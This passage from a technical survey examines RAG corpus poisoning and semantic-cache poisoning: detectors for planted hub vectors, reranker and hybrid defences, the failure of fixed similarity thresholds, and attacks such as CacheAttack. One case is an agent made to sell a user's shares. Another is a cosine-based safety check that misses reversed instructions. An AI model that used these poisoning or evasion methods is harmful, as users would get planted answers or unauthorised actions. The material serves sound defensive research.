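Detection leaves the ranking rule unchanged and looks for suspicious items. Li and colleagues divide the database into clusters and take 1% of the vectors in each as probes. They find each probe's nearest neighbours and count how many times each stored vector appears among them. If h is a vector's count and m is the median count among vectors that appear at least once, they remove every vector with

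h > 2m

They leave zero counts out of the median because most vectors never appear, and including them would make it zero.

This rule reduced the planted vectors' share of top-10 places from 93.7% to 1.1% on HotpotQA and from 80.5% to 1.1% on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions the share fell less, from 83.2% to 31.8%. Li and colleagues think that set has more natural hubs, which makes planted vectors harder to distinguish from genuine ones. On clean databases the rule kept over 99% of the original top-10 results and removed only about 0.1% of the vectors, so it reduces accuracy far less than any of the corrections that worked.

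The method needs much more computation as the database grows, because the number of probes grows too and the system has to search the whole database for each one. The full MS MARCO corpus is 88 times the size of the test database, so an exact search would take about 88², or 7,700, times as many comparisons. Li and colleagues consider the method impractical for very large indexes.

They did not test an attacker who knew the rule, but its arithmetic suggests what one could do. A database of 100,000 vectors has about 1,000 probes. If m is 1, the rule removes a vector only when it appears for three or more probes, so each planted vector can reach about 0.2% of queries without being removed. Filling the top 10 for every query would then take about 5,000 planted vectors, or 5% of the database. That would make a broad attack difficult, although a large number of planted vectors could also raise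 m and loosen the rule. The rule would hardly hinder an attacker targeting one narrow topic.

#### The Adversarial Hubness Detector

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) presents an open-source scanner, developed mainly at Cisco, that also counts appearances but combines several signals. In the paper's tests, the scanner sends 10,000 probe queries, half random stored items and half cluster centroids, and gives more weight to appearances near the top of the results. It then measures how far each item's count is above the median, in units of the median absolute deviation. A few extreme items barely affect the median or the median absolute deviation, but they would inflate a mean and standard deviation, which would make those items look less unusual.

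A second signal is how widely an item's appearances are spread across subjects. The scanner groups the probe queries into n clusters and computes

spread = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log n

where pⱼ is the share of the item's appearances that come from cluster j. The result is 0 if they all come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from all. Universal hubs scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one subject 0.06.

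One smaller check looks for near-duplicates, and another looks for items that keep appearing when the scanner adds noise to the queries. The reasoning behind the noise check is confusing. Habler and colleagues say it catches "brittle" hubs, which lose many of their appearances under noise, but their algorithm gives a higher suspicion score to items that keep them.

The scanner ranks items by a weighted sum of these signals, and a person reviews the top of the list. Two image collections each had about 5,000 items, including ten planted universal hubs. In each collection, the top ten items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a similar collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs took the top five places.

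These hubs may have been easier to detect than hubs made from actual images or text. Habler and colleagues optimised the planted vectors directly, without having to produce an image or text with those embeddings. The pictures that Zhang and colleagues altered were not as close to the captions as the centroid was, so a hub made from an actual picture stands out less.

Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to detect. Habler and colleagues planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless universal hubs and reviewed the ten most suspicious items. All ten were universal hubs, so the review found none of the targeted ones. When the scanner used only probe queries about the right subject, it found all ten targeted hubs. But a defender doesn't know which subject to check. One of the image collections has 101 categories, and reviewing ten items for each could mean checking 1,010 items, a fifth of the collection.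 An attacker might also plant universal hubs as decoys to use up the reviewers' time.

To measure false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with nothing planted among them. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 harmless passages. All of them scored below 10, so a cutoff of 10 would have raised no false alarms, and it would still have caught the planted hubs in the other tests, which scored 13 to 17. But those hubs were planted in collections of about 5,000 items. The same 10,000 probes cover a million passages much more thinly, so a hub planted there might score differently.

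The counts also become less informative as the number of planted items grows, because these items shift the median. When planted items made up at most 2% of the corpus, the scanner's main signal ranked every planted item above every genuine one in all five collections tested. At 10%, in a collection of computer code, the planted item ranked higher in only 76% of random pairs of one planted and one genuine item. Habler and colleagues made their hubs without taking the detector into account, and they list attackers who adapt to it as a limitation and a topic for future work.

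### Adding a second measure of relevance

A planted item that scores well on embedding similarity may score badly on another measure. Hybrid retrieval combines the embedding ranking with a keyword ranking such as BM25's. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each item by adding 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in. A planted passage that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the keyword list gets 1/61, or 0.016. A genuine passage that ranks fifth in both lists gets 2/65, or 0.031, so it ranks higher overall.

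*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a simple mix of BM25 and vector search blocked all of its two-document, gradient-guided attacks. This fits the earlier finding that passages optimised for broad sets of questions fail against BM25. But an attacker who expects a particular query can include its words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), planted text that repeated the query accounted for most of the damage to BM25's results, and added text could also shift hybrid rankings. A planted passage that ranks first in both the BM25 and vector lists gets the highest possible combined score, 2/61.

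A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved passage and sorts the candidates again. This should work well against the Black-Hole Attack, because a vector at a cluster's centre does nothing to make its attached text relevant, though Li and colleagues did not test it. Against planted text that stays close to the subject, the gain is smaller. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) measured how often its planted passages reached the top 10:

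| Defence | Planted passage in the top 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 84.6% |
| Small reranker | 73.2% |
| Larger rerankers | 68.4 to 68.9% |
| Small reranker with hybrid retrieval | 67.3% |

The paper recommends reranking as one layer of defence, which adds 100 to 200 milliseconds per query. Even the strongest combination of defences stopped only about a fifth of the otherwise successful attacks.

Attackers have begun adapting to rerankers. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) starts with a fluent passage that appears to answer the query, then optimises it for the retriever and a reranker together. The attacker does not need the target's own reranker, because passages prepared with a public one also worked on others of similar design. *SilentRetrieval* also includes an adaptive attack, but only against the smallest of its three rerankers, so how well the two larger ones would resist such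 an attack is still unknown.

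## Why one fixed threshold does not fit all queries, models and corpora

Even when nobody has tampered with its corpus, a system that uses a similarity threshold sometimes accepts items that do not match (false accepts) and rejects items that do (false rejects). A fixed threshold works only if a given score means roughly the same thing for every query and every stored item, but the usual way of training embedding models does not ensure this.

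The loss that Karpukhin and colleagues minimised compares a question's score with the right passage, s⁺, to its scores with wrong ones, s⁻. Suppose we add a constant b to all of one question's scores:

e^(s⁺ + b) / ( e^(s⁺ + b) + Σ e^(s⁻ + b) ) = e^(s⁺) / ( e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻) )

Adding a constant b to every passage's score for one query leaves the softmax training loss unchanged, because the factor e^b cancels. The right passage can therefore score 0.9 for one question and 0.6 for another without any penalty, as long as the wrong passages score correspondingly lower. Relative scores are enough for top-k retrieval, which only ranks the passages for one query, but a fixed threshold compares scores across queries. Rossi, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval*, give the same reason why cosine scores are hard to interpret. In product search at Walmart, where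 few products are relevant to a query, they report that a cosine cutoff often fails to filter out the irrelevant ones.

### Score scales differ between models

Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, ran the same semantic cache with two embedding models, MiniLM and gte-base. With MiniLM, they counted two queries as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.55, which is well above that model's average of about 0 for random pairs of queries. On gte-base, which is strongly anisotropic, random pairs average between 0.69 and 0.76, so the same threshold accepted practically everything and the cache's hit rate was 100%.

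The simplified model of a crowded space roughly estimates how far the scale shifts by turning a cosine of c into r + (1 − r)c, where r is the average cosine of random texts. With r between 0.69 and 0.76, a cosine of 0.55 becomes 0.86 to 0.89. Kulkarni and colleagues got a similar figure using a different method. MiniLM's threshold of 0.55 was the median similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour, so they set gte-base's threshold to its own median, 0.85. This made the cache usable again, but hit rates still differed from MiniLM's by up to 19 percentage points.

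Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, compared eight models on program code. They wanted to find functions that engineers could reuse from one household appliance in another, and they used automatic checks, such as whether two functions control the same hardware, to decide which pairs were compatible. For each model they then chose the highest threshold that kept all the compatible pairs:

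| Model | Threshold | Compatible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.528 | 20 |
| MiniLM | 0.561 | 16 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.574 | 12 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.644 | 18 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.654 | 21 |
| BGE-small | 0.706 | 23 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.886 | 8 |
| E5-small | 0.915 | 10 |

According to Talukder and colleagues, a score of 0.71 is a strong match for BGE-small, while E5-small gives most pairs of distinct functions a score near 0.85. They report that the highest threshold is 1.73 times the lowest (0.915 / 0.528). The individual thresholds are less reliable than the ratio's precision suggests. Each is the highest value that keeps every compatible pair, which is the score of the lowest-scoring compatible pair. Each threshold therefore depends on one pair out of 8 to 23, and an unusual pair could move it a long way. The general finding that models need different thresholds is still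 believable because it agrees with the much larger comparison of MiniLM and gte-base.

Software often comes with a fixed threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined nine places in published code that compare a cosine similarity with a constant, and found constants from 0.30 to 0.95. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, accepts an answer as correct at 0.8. LangChain, a similar toolkit, discards a document as redundant at 0.95. Defaults like these do not change with the embedding model the user has installed.

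### Broad and specific queries

Even with one model and one corpus, queries differ in how many stored items lie close to them. *Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices* (2025) set one search radius for each of several datasets and counted the vectors within it for each query. Most queries had no results, and a few had a very large number. The pattern was weaker in some collections, including Wikipedia and MS MARCO.

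Some variation in the number of results per query is appropriate, since a question about an obscure subject may have no good answers in the corpus. *pEBR* (2024) estimates a separate cutoff for each query at the same probability level, and popular queries then retrieve more items than rare ones. That alone doesn't prove that the best threshold differs between queries, because a popular query could have more good matches above the same score.

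The geometry gives a better reason to expect a difference. Suppose 100 passages are relevant to the broad query "hiking", and their average cosine with one another is 0.4. By the formula for the mean direction, no query vector can have an average cosine with them above

√(0.4 + 0.6/100) = 0.64

A threshold of 0.65 must therefore reject some of these passages, however well the model places the query. A more specific query, about waterproofing leather boots, might have five relevant passages that say much the same thing and have an average cosine of 0.8 with one another. The ceiling is then √(0.8 + 0.2/5), or 0.92. Passages about suede boots or leather jackets could easily score above 0.65 without answering the question.

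A threshold that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones for one query may fail for another. For example, the relevant passages for a query about hiking might all score at least 0.52, and everything else below 0.46. For a query about boots, the relevant passages might score at least 0.88 and the irrelevant ones up to 0.79. A threshold of 0.5 works perfectly for the first query and 0.85 for the second, but no single value works for both.

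A small change to a threshold can make a large difference to a single query's results. In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) test how completely AI agents can find a document's passages by searching for them. Their system returns every passage with a similarity above 0.65, a value they chose after trying 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. For one example query, the three best passages scored 0.697, 0.628 and 0.600. The query returned all three at the 0.60 threshold and one at 0.65, and it would have returned none at 0.70. The best agents found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages, and that figure presumably depends on the threshold too.

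Požarnik Vavken, Eftimov and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems*, tried to derive a threshold from their corpus, a database of over 32,000 foods. Their system normally turns a question into an exact filter, such as more than 12 grams of protein, and uses similarity when it can't. They measured the distances between all the stored foods and tested cutoffs at the mean and one standard deviation either side of it. On the hardest questions, the strictest cutoff gave the best average F1 across four language models, 0.424, but Claude did slightly better with the cutoff at the mean. No combination of model and cutoff scored above 0.45. A better threshold would probably not have helped much, because many of these questions depend on conditions that similarity cannot measure, such as whether a food's protein and fat add up to more than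 80 grams.

### Why larger collections need higher thresholds

A threshold that works on a small test collection may let in many irrelevant items when the collection grows. Suppose the scores of irrelevant items follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Among N such items, the expected number that reach a threshold τ is

N × P( Z ≥ (τ − μ)/σ )

where Z is a standard normal variable. Take a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.08 and a threshold of 0.65. The threshold is then 4.375 standard deviations above the mean, and an irrelevant item reaches it about six times in a million:

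| Irrelevant items in the collection | Expected number at or above 0.65 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1 million | 6 |
| 21 million (the Wikipedia index of Karpukhin and colleagues) | 127 |

In a collection of a thousand items, a threshold of 0.65 seems to work almost perfectly. In a collection of a million, the threshold would have to rise to about 0.76 to keep the expected number of irrelevant results as low, which would reject any relevant item scoring between 0.65 and 0.76.

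The calculation holds even if the items are not independent, because expected numbers always add up. *AdaWidth* (2026) uses the same fact to analyse retrieval from collections with many near-duplicates. Duplicates do change how the false accepts are distributed. Copies of one passage reach the threshold together, so some queries get a batch of irrelevant results and most get none. *Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices* also found in real data that larger samples from the same source put more items within a fixed radius. A semantic cache grows as it runs, so a threshold that was strict enough in its first week may be too loose a year later.

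This estimate assumes a normal distribution and depends heavily on the far tail. If the standard deviation were 0.10 instead of 0.08, the expected number in a million would be 233 instead of 6. Real collections also contain items on the query's subject that don't answer it. Suppose one item in 10,000 is like this, and their scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A million items would include 100 of them, and about 27 would reach the threshold, compared with 6 from the rest of the collection.

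Developers have to measure how often irrelevant items reach the threshold on their own data, which takes a large sample. If none of 1,000 irrelevant items reaches it, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would let through 3,000 of every million irrelevant items.

### Small edits that change the answer

The errors described so far come from using one threshold where several would work better. Separate thresholds for each model, query and corpus would still leave another kind of error, because a text's meaning can change completely while its embedding barely changes.

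Frias tested a safety check from a working AI system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. One test changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer it. The pair scored 0.9608, so the change passed. The check caught none of the 56 edits that altered an instruction's meaning, all of which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because 15 faithful rewrites scored in an overlapping range, from 0.869 to 0.993.

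Negation was not the worst case. Frias measured how often a faithful rewrite scored higher than a harmful edit, where 50% is what chance would give and 100% would be perfect:

| Type of edit | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0% | 12.5% |
| Changed quantity or unit | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Negation | 43.3% | 44.2% |
| Deleted condition | 48.0% | 46.7% |

In the first set, every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite. Frias attributes this to word overlap. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while restating it faithfully may replace nearly all of its words. In another of Frias's test sets, naturally written reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%.

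Embeddings do reflect meaning to some extent. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest of nine model configurations scored the paraphrase higher 79 to 90% of the time. But the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few, depending on the model and task. The test sets have only ten pairs per category and come from a single project, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

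*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests two edits to a long sentence stating that funding for grants "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. A threshold of 0.97 would therefore reject the harmless change and accept the reversal. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negations with harmless insertions more systematically and finds that some models' embeddings do not distinguish them, though others' do. The consequences could be serious in medicine, where *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may score as highly similar.

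*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers' embeddings depended more on how the numbers are written than on their values. As text, 9,000 looks much more like 1,000 than 999 does, although 999 is almost the same quantity as 1,000. Recent large models had the same problem, so a bigger model may not fix it.

Pieces of program code can also look alike but do different things. Talukder and colleagues inspected 40 pairs of functions that had no hardware in common and found none that an engineer could reuse without modification. Twelve pairs had a similarity of at least 0.90. One of these, which scored 0.960, paired a function that reads a sensor with one that operates a light and a buzzer.

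### When right and wrong matches overlap

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the resulting limit for semantic caches. If a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one. Suppose a developer checks ten pairs of queries by hand. Five pairs can share an answer, and score 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.72. The other five need different answers, and score 0.96, 0.90, 0.79, 0.66 and 0.55. The possible thresholds give these errors:

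| Threshold | False accepts | False rejects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Every threshold here results in at least three errors. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a cache, a false reject means running the language model once more, while a false accept gives a user the answer to a different question. A developer who wants no false accepts has to set the threshold at 0.97 here, which rejects four of the five useful matches.

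To check how many of their cache's matches were useful, Kulkarni and colleagues sampled matches made by MiniLM at the 0.55 threshold and asked a language model whether a complete, correct answer to the old query would also be one for the new query. By this test, only 2.1 to 3.9% of the matches were useful on two of their three datasets, real chatbot requests and questions from the website Quora. The cache had answered 51 to 60% of queries with stored answers, but by this estimate only 1.1 to 2.2% of all queries got a useful one.

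A better threshold would do less badly than the one Kulkarni and colleagues used. They set it at the median similarity between nearest neighbours, which ensured that roughly half of the queries would match something, whether or not a suitable answer existed. They had also removed exact duplicates, which are the easiest queries to answer correctly from a cache. The judge was a fairly small model with strict instructions, and they checked its verdicts against those of another copy of the same model, which tests consistency but not accuracy. The result is good evidence that a high hit rate is a poor indicator of quality, but weaker evidence about caches with stricter thresholds.

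### Where a fixed threshold works

Some systems do well with one fixed threshold. In *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems*, Ghaffari, Bahranifard and Akbari (2025) combined two embedding models to recognise duplicate questions on Quora. They chose a threshold of 0.80 because it gave the best F1 on a validation set. They describe the overlap between duplicates and other pairs as minimal, but on 15,000 test pairs the system accepted 17% of non-duplicates and missed 12% of duplicates, for an overall accuracy of 86%.

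Ghaffari and colleagues' training method probably helped. They trained the combined model on other pairs from the same dataset, with a loss that penalises any distance between duplicates and any pair of non-duplicates closer than a set margin. Adding a constant to every score would change this loss, so training gives the scores a common scale.

Half of the test pairs were duplicates, which makes the threshold look better than it might in use. If only one in ten candidate pairs were duplicates and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 pairs would produce 88 correct matches and 153 wrong ones, so nearly two thirds of the cache's answers would be wrong.

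*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) describes a system that is less sensitive to the exact threshold. The system improves machine-learning code by trial and error. Before it runs a resource-intensive experiment, a language model compares several proposed changes, using records of every earlier attempt whose cosine similarity to the proposal is at least 0.40. In the later stages of a project, the language model's choices were right 83.5% of the time with these records and 56.9% without them. Accuracy was about the same for any threshold from 0.40 to 0.55 and dropped only at 0.35, where the system retrieved too many loosely related attempts.

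Ji and Ding's system and Kulkarni and colleagues' semantic cache used the same version of MiniLM. A threshold of 0.55 worked well in the first, but almost all the matches it let through in the second were wrong. Ji and Ding's system searches only earlier attempts at the same task, so even its weaker matches are related to the proposal. A language model also reads the retrieved records and can disregard unhelpful ones, whereas a semantic cache sends the saved answer straight to the user.

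The right similarity threshold depends on the dataset and the kind of request. *KGCache* (2026) saves the facts that a system looked up for one question and reuses them for similar ones. With a suitable threshold for each dataset, 0.90 for one and 0.95 for the other, its F1 stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the same system without a cache. *Semantic Caching of Contextual Summaries for Efficient Question-Answering with Language Models* (2025) reuses document summaries and found a good range between 0.85 and 0.9 on Natural Questions. At 0.9, the cache could serve about a fifth of the questions. Reused summaries did worse than a general summary when the similarity between questions was below 0.6. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends higher thresholds for code than for ordinary text.

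In each case, the developers used one embedding setup on a narrow kind of text and chose the threshold with data from the same setting. Most of the systems reuse background material instead of a finished answer, so a wrong match does less damage. Ghaffari and colleagues' cache does return finished answers, and has the clearest error rates of the group.

A rule that works well on one set of texts may work poorly on another. Frias tried to repair the faulty safety check with a rule that combined the cosine with the number of shared words, fitted on a separate collection of texts. The rule was then tested on two sets of edited instructions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and harmful edits) was 75.0% on the first set but 53.3% on the second, which came from a different writing session. Guessing would give 50%. In the first set, harmful edits usually shared more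 words with the original than faithful ones did, but in the second, the word overlap between faithful rewrites and the original ranged from almost zero to nearly 80%.

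## How a fixed threshold can be attacked: false matches in semantic caches

A semantic cache gives one user an answer that a language model wrote for another whenever the cosine similarity between the new query and a stored one reaches the threshold τ.

An attacker plants an answer by sending a query whose embedding is close to that of a target query, which they expect other users to send. The planted query must also lead the language model to give the answer the attacker wants to spread.

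### Why a constant is a convenient target

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 accepts every query within about 37 degrees of a stored one. At 0.9 the limit is about 26 degrees, and at 0.95 it is about 18. When no other stored query is close, a planted query 36 degrees from the target works as well at the 0.8 threshold as one 5 degrees away. The attacker can use this leeway to add text that is unrelated to the target query but controls the answer.

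Many operators keep the threshold their software suggests, which makes it easy to guess. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists thresholds of 0.8 for Microsoft Azure and 0.75 for Amazon's AWS. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to suspicious behaviour, so even if a stored query suddenly matches hundreds of different queries, the next one still needs only the same score.

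Two queries that match the same stored query can be quite unlike each other. If they lie on opposite sides of it, each at the limit, their cosine is

cos(2 arccos τ) = 2τ² − 1

If two queries each match a third at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, their similarity to each other can be as low as 0.28. At a threshold of 0.95, the minimum is 0.81. With a low threshold, an attacker can therefore place one query between several different target queries and serve the same answer to all of them.

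When several cached queries match, the cache returns the answer to the closest one, which may not be the attacker's. Wu and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less often as the other cached queries became more similar to the target. The number of cached queries, which they varied from 0 to 5,000, made little difference. Users are therefore protected while the cache holds a correct answer to nearly the same question, which it won't if nobody has asked one recently.

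### Cache keys and secure hashes

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* explains the weakness by comparing cache keys with hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short key of fixed length. A secure one has the avalanche effect: any small change to the input changes the key completely. Ideally, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with a probability of 50%, so someone looking for two texts with the same key learns nothing from a near miss.

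A semantic cache needs the opposite property, locality, which means its key must stay almost the same when a user rewords a question. The paper concludes that locality conflicts with resistance to collisions, so a cache that reuses more answers is easier to attack.

This explains why the search methods described earlier work on caches. The similarity score rises gradually as a text approaches the target, so an attacker can tell which changes help. The argument does not prove that every possible semantic cache is vulnerable, because a cache needs matching keys only for queries that can share an answer. A model that gave those queries the same key and all others random keys would have both properties. Current embedding models are far from this, since they often place a sentence and its negation close together.

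#### A lower bound on false hits

The paper also gives a lower bound on the share of matches that are wrong. Let h be the share of queries that match a stored entry, and v the share for which its answer would be correct. The correct matches cannot make up more than v of all queries, so

share of matches that are wrong ≥ (h − v) / h = 1 − v/h

Suppose the cached answer is correct for 10% of queries, but 30% match it. Out of 1,000 queries, 300 match and at most 100 of those matches are correct, so at least 200, or two thirds, are false hits. If a lower threshold let 50% of queries match, at least four fifths of the matches would be false.

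The bound is informative only when more queries match than could correctly reuse the answer. If 8% match and 10% could reuse it, the bound is negative, and the matches could be all correct or all wrong. A high hit rate is not in itself a problem, since a cache that matched 30% of queries might make no mistakes if 60% could reuse the answer.

False matches are common even without an attacker. *Similarity Is Not Validity* replayed three sets of requests through a cache that used the E5-small model and a threshold of 0.90. The sets came from tests of vCache, a cache designed to limit its error rate. Matches were wrong 84.2% of the time for chatbot prompts, 85.8% for search queries and 46.7% for classification tasks.

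The bound and these measurements concern how often false hits occur in ordinary traffic, not how easily an attacker can cause one. An attacker needs only one text that passes, however unlikely it is to arise by chance. If embeddings were spread evenly in 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.8 between two unrelated queries would be about 22 standard deviations above the average. Such a score would practically never occur by accident, but an attacker who improves a text step by step could still reach it.

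### CacheAttack

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* tests an attack called CacheAttack. The attacker uses a gradient-guided search on a public embedding model to find text that, when added to a malicious instruction, moves its embedding towards that of the target query. They send the result to the cache, send the target query, and infer from the response time whether the two matched. One version of the attack checks every candidate on the real system, while the other tests candidates on the attacker's own copy first, which takes less time and is harder to notice.

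The researchers drew 50 harmless questions from Natural Questions and set the threshold to 0.8 on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. They also attacked the caching services of AWS and Azure. For comparison, they used a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines texts by trial and error. The hit rate here is the share of harmless queries that received an answer the attacker had planted:

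| Cache | Genetic algorithm | CacheAttack, all checks on the real system | CacheAttack, own copy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 36.2% | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| AWS Bedrock | 12.4% | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure | 15.2% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

On GPTCache, 81.1% and 77.1% of the harmless queries received a response that carried out the malicious instruction. These rates differ from the hit rates partly because the language model sometimes refused. They cover only 50 questions, presumably with several attempts at each, since one attempt per question would give only multiples of 2%.

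The attack does not require the cache's own embedding model. For the GPTCache test, the researchers optimised the text on BGE-small, while the cache used E5-small. They also tried every combination of four small models:

| Model the cache uses | Text optimised on MiniLM | Text optimised on GTE | Text optimised on E5 | Text optimised on BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
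| GTE | 78.6% | 92.1% | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| E5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

Attacks transferred best between MiniLM and GTE and between E5 and BGE, but even with the worst combination of models they succeeded about half the time. Each text targets only one known query, as in the tests of Chang and colleagues, but here it has to reach a fixed score instead of outranking genuine passages.

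The consequences are more serious when the cache serves an AI agent that acts for the user. In a test with software tools, the attack reduced how often the agent chose the right tool from 93.2% of tasks to 8.7%. (The paper's formula for the second figure counts choices of the attacker's tool instead, but its conclusions make sense only if the figure counts choices of the right one.) In a demonstration with a trading agent, the attacker planted an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the question matched that entry, and the agent sold the shares from that user's account.

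#### Why clean queries produced no hits

The GPTCache result includes a hit rate of 0.0% for clean queries, which raises a question about the threshold. Talukder and colleagues found that E5-small gives most pairs of distinct program functions a score near 0.85. If unrelated queries also scored that high, nearly every query would pass a threshold of 0.8 without any attack.

The hit rate in the clean condition is probably zero because of how it is defined. It counts only matches with planted entries, so if the attacker planted nothing, it is zero however many harmless queries match each other. The paper does not define the clean condition further. The zero is therefore not evidence that accidental matches were rare, and it does not measure how often the malicious instructions would have matched without the optimised text.

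Other results suggest that unrelated texts did not all pass. If they had, the genetic algorithm and the texts optimised on MiniLM would both have scored close to 100%, instead of 36.2% and 54.2%. The 0.85 figure comes from program code, and natural-language texts may score lower. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured an average of 0.69 between an unrelated message and ordinary queries on E5.

The way the researchers computed the embeddings may also have changed the scale. According to *Similarity Is Not Validity*, which has several of the same authors, the attack's code uses the vector of a special first token as the embedding. E5's own method adds a prefix to the text and averages the vectors of all tokens. The simplest way to settle this would be to plant the malicious instructions without the optimised text and count the matches.

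*LaCache*, by a different research group, provides better evidence that the optimisation matters. It repeated the attack with 500 samples on a larger BGE model. On that model, at least 99% of unrelated query pairs had a cosine below 0.70, and 99% of paraphrases had a cosine of at least 0.84. The planted queries matched their targets 80% of the time on BGE and 79% on MiniLM. The attack can therefore work even when the model does not give everything a high score, although some of the hits on E5-small might have happened without the optimisation.

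### Poisoning a cache with ordinary sentences

Wu and colleagues achieved similar success without optimising anything. A text that contains the target question is already close to it, so their black-box attack repeats the question and adds a request or misleading background that steers the answer. These texts had an average similarity of 0.87 to the target. When they had access to the cache's models, Wu and colleagues optimised the wording and raised the average to 0.94.

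They tested the black-box attack on caches holding 1,000 other queries. Depending on how the text steered the answer, the attack succeeded in 76 to 87% of attempts on AWS, 85 to 91% on Azure, 77 to 93% on Alibaba's service and 78 to 94% on GPTCache. GPTCache selects candidates with one model and rescores them with another, but the second score did little to stop the attack.

Differently worded questions also received the planted answers. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 20 rewordings of each of 20 target questions. On average, 95.7% of the rewordings received the planted answer in the black-box attack, compared with 70.0% when the researchers had optimised the text. They attribute the difference to the optimisation fitting the text more closely to one exact wording. An attacker who wants to reach many people may therefore do better with the simpler black-box attack.

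Planted answers do not last long in some caches. GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries by default, and Alibaba's service deletes each entry after 10 seconds, so an attacker has to keep resubmitting the query. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a busy service may push planted entries out quickly, but they argue that occasional hits can still mislead many people over time.

The attacker also needs the language model to produce the false answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* tested a version in which each planted query was fluent and about as long as an ordinary question. These shorter, more natural queries leave less room for text that steers the answer. Without any defence, only 30.0% of them both matched the target and produced the false answer, compared with 80.2% for Wu and colleagues' attack and 91.6% for CacheAttack.

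### Raising the threshold

An obvious defense is to raise the threshold. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, CacheAttack's success declined gradually as the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.90. Wu and colleagues report that their attack's success stayed stable up to 0.95 and fell sharply only above that. This is hard to reconcile with their similarity measurements. On the dataset used for this test, their three kinds of black-box text had average scores of 0.82, 0.87 and 0.93 on the model that applies the threshold, so a threshold of 0.95 should already have stopped many of them.

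*Similarity Is Not Validity* makes a fairer comparison by giving every defence the same cost. It set each one to reject about 5% of valid matches on E5-small, then measured how many planted entries it blocked:

| Defence | CacheAttack | Attack of Wu and colleagues | Short fluent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| Secret salt | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% |
| Perplexity | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
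| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% |
| LaCache | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| Deletion Gain with answer check | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% |

A higher threshold stops most CacheAttack attempts because their texts contain a lot of material unrelated to the target question, which limits their similarity scores. The other two attacks include a rewording of the question, so many of their texts score as high as legitimate paraphrases. A threshold high enough to block them would also prevent much of the answer reuse that makes the cache worthwhile.

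### Secret salts and perplexity checks

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* tested salting, a technique borrowed from password storage. The cache adds a secret random string, the salt, to every query before embedding it, so an attacker cannot calculate the exact embedding a text will receive. The most effective configuration lowered CacheAttack's hit rate by 21.0 percentage points, which would still leave it above 60%.

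Salting protects passwords because adding a few secret characters to the input of a secure hash changes the whole result, which is called the avalanche effect. Embedding models lack this effect, so adding the same string to the planted query and the target query probably moves both in a similar direction and leaves them close together.

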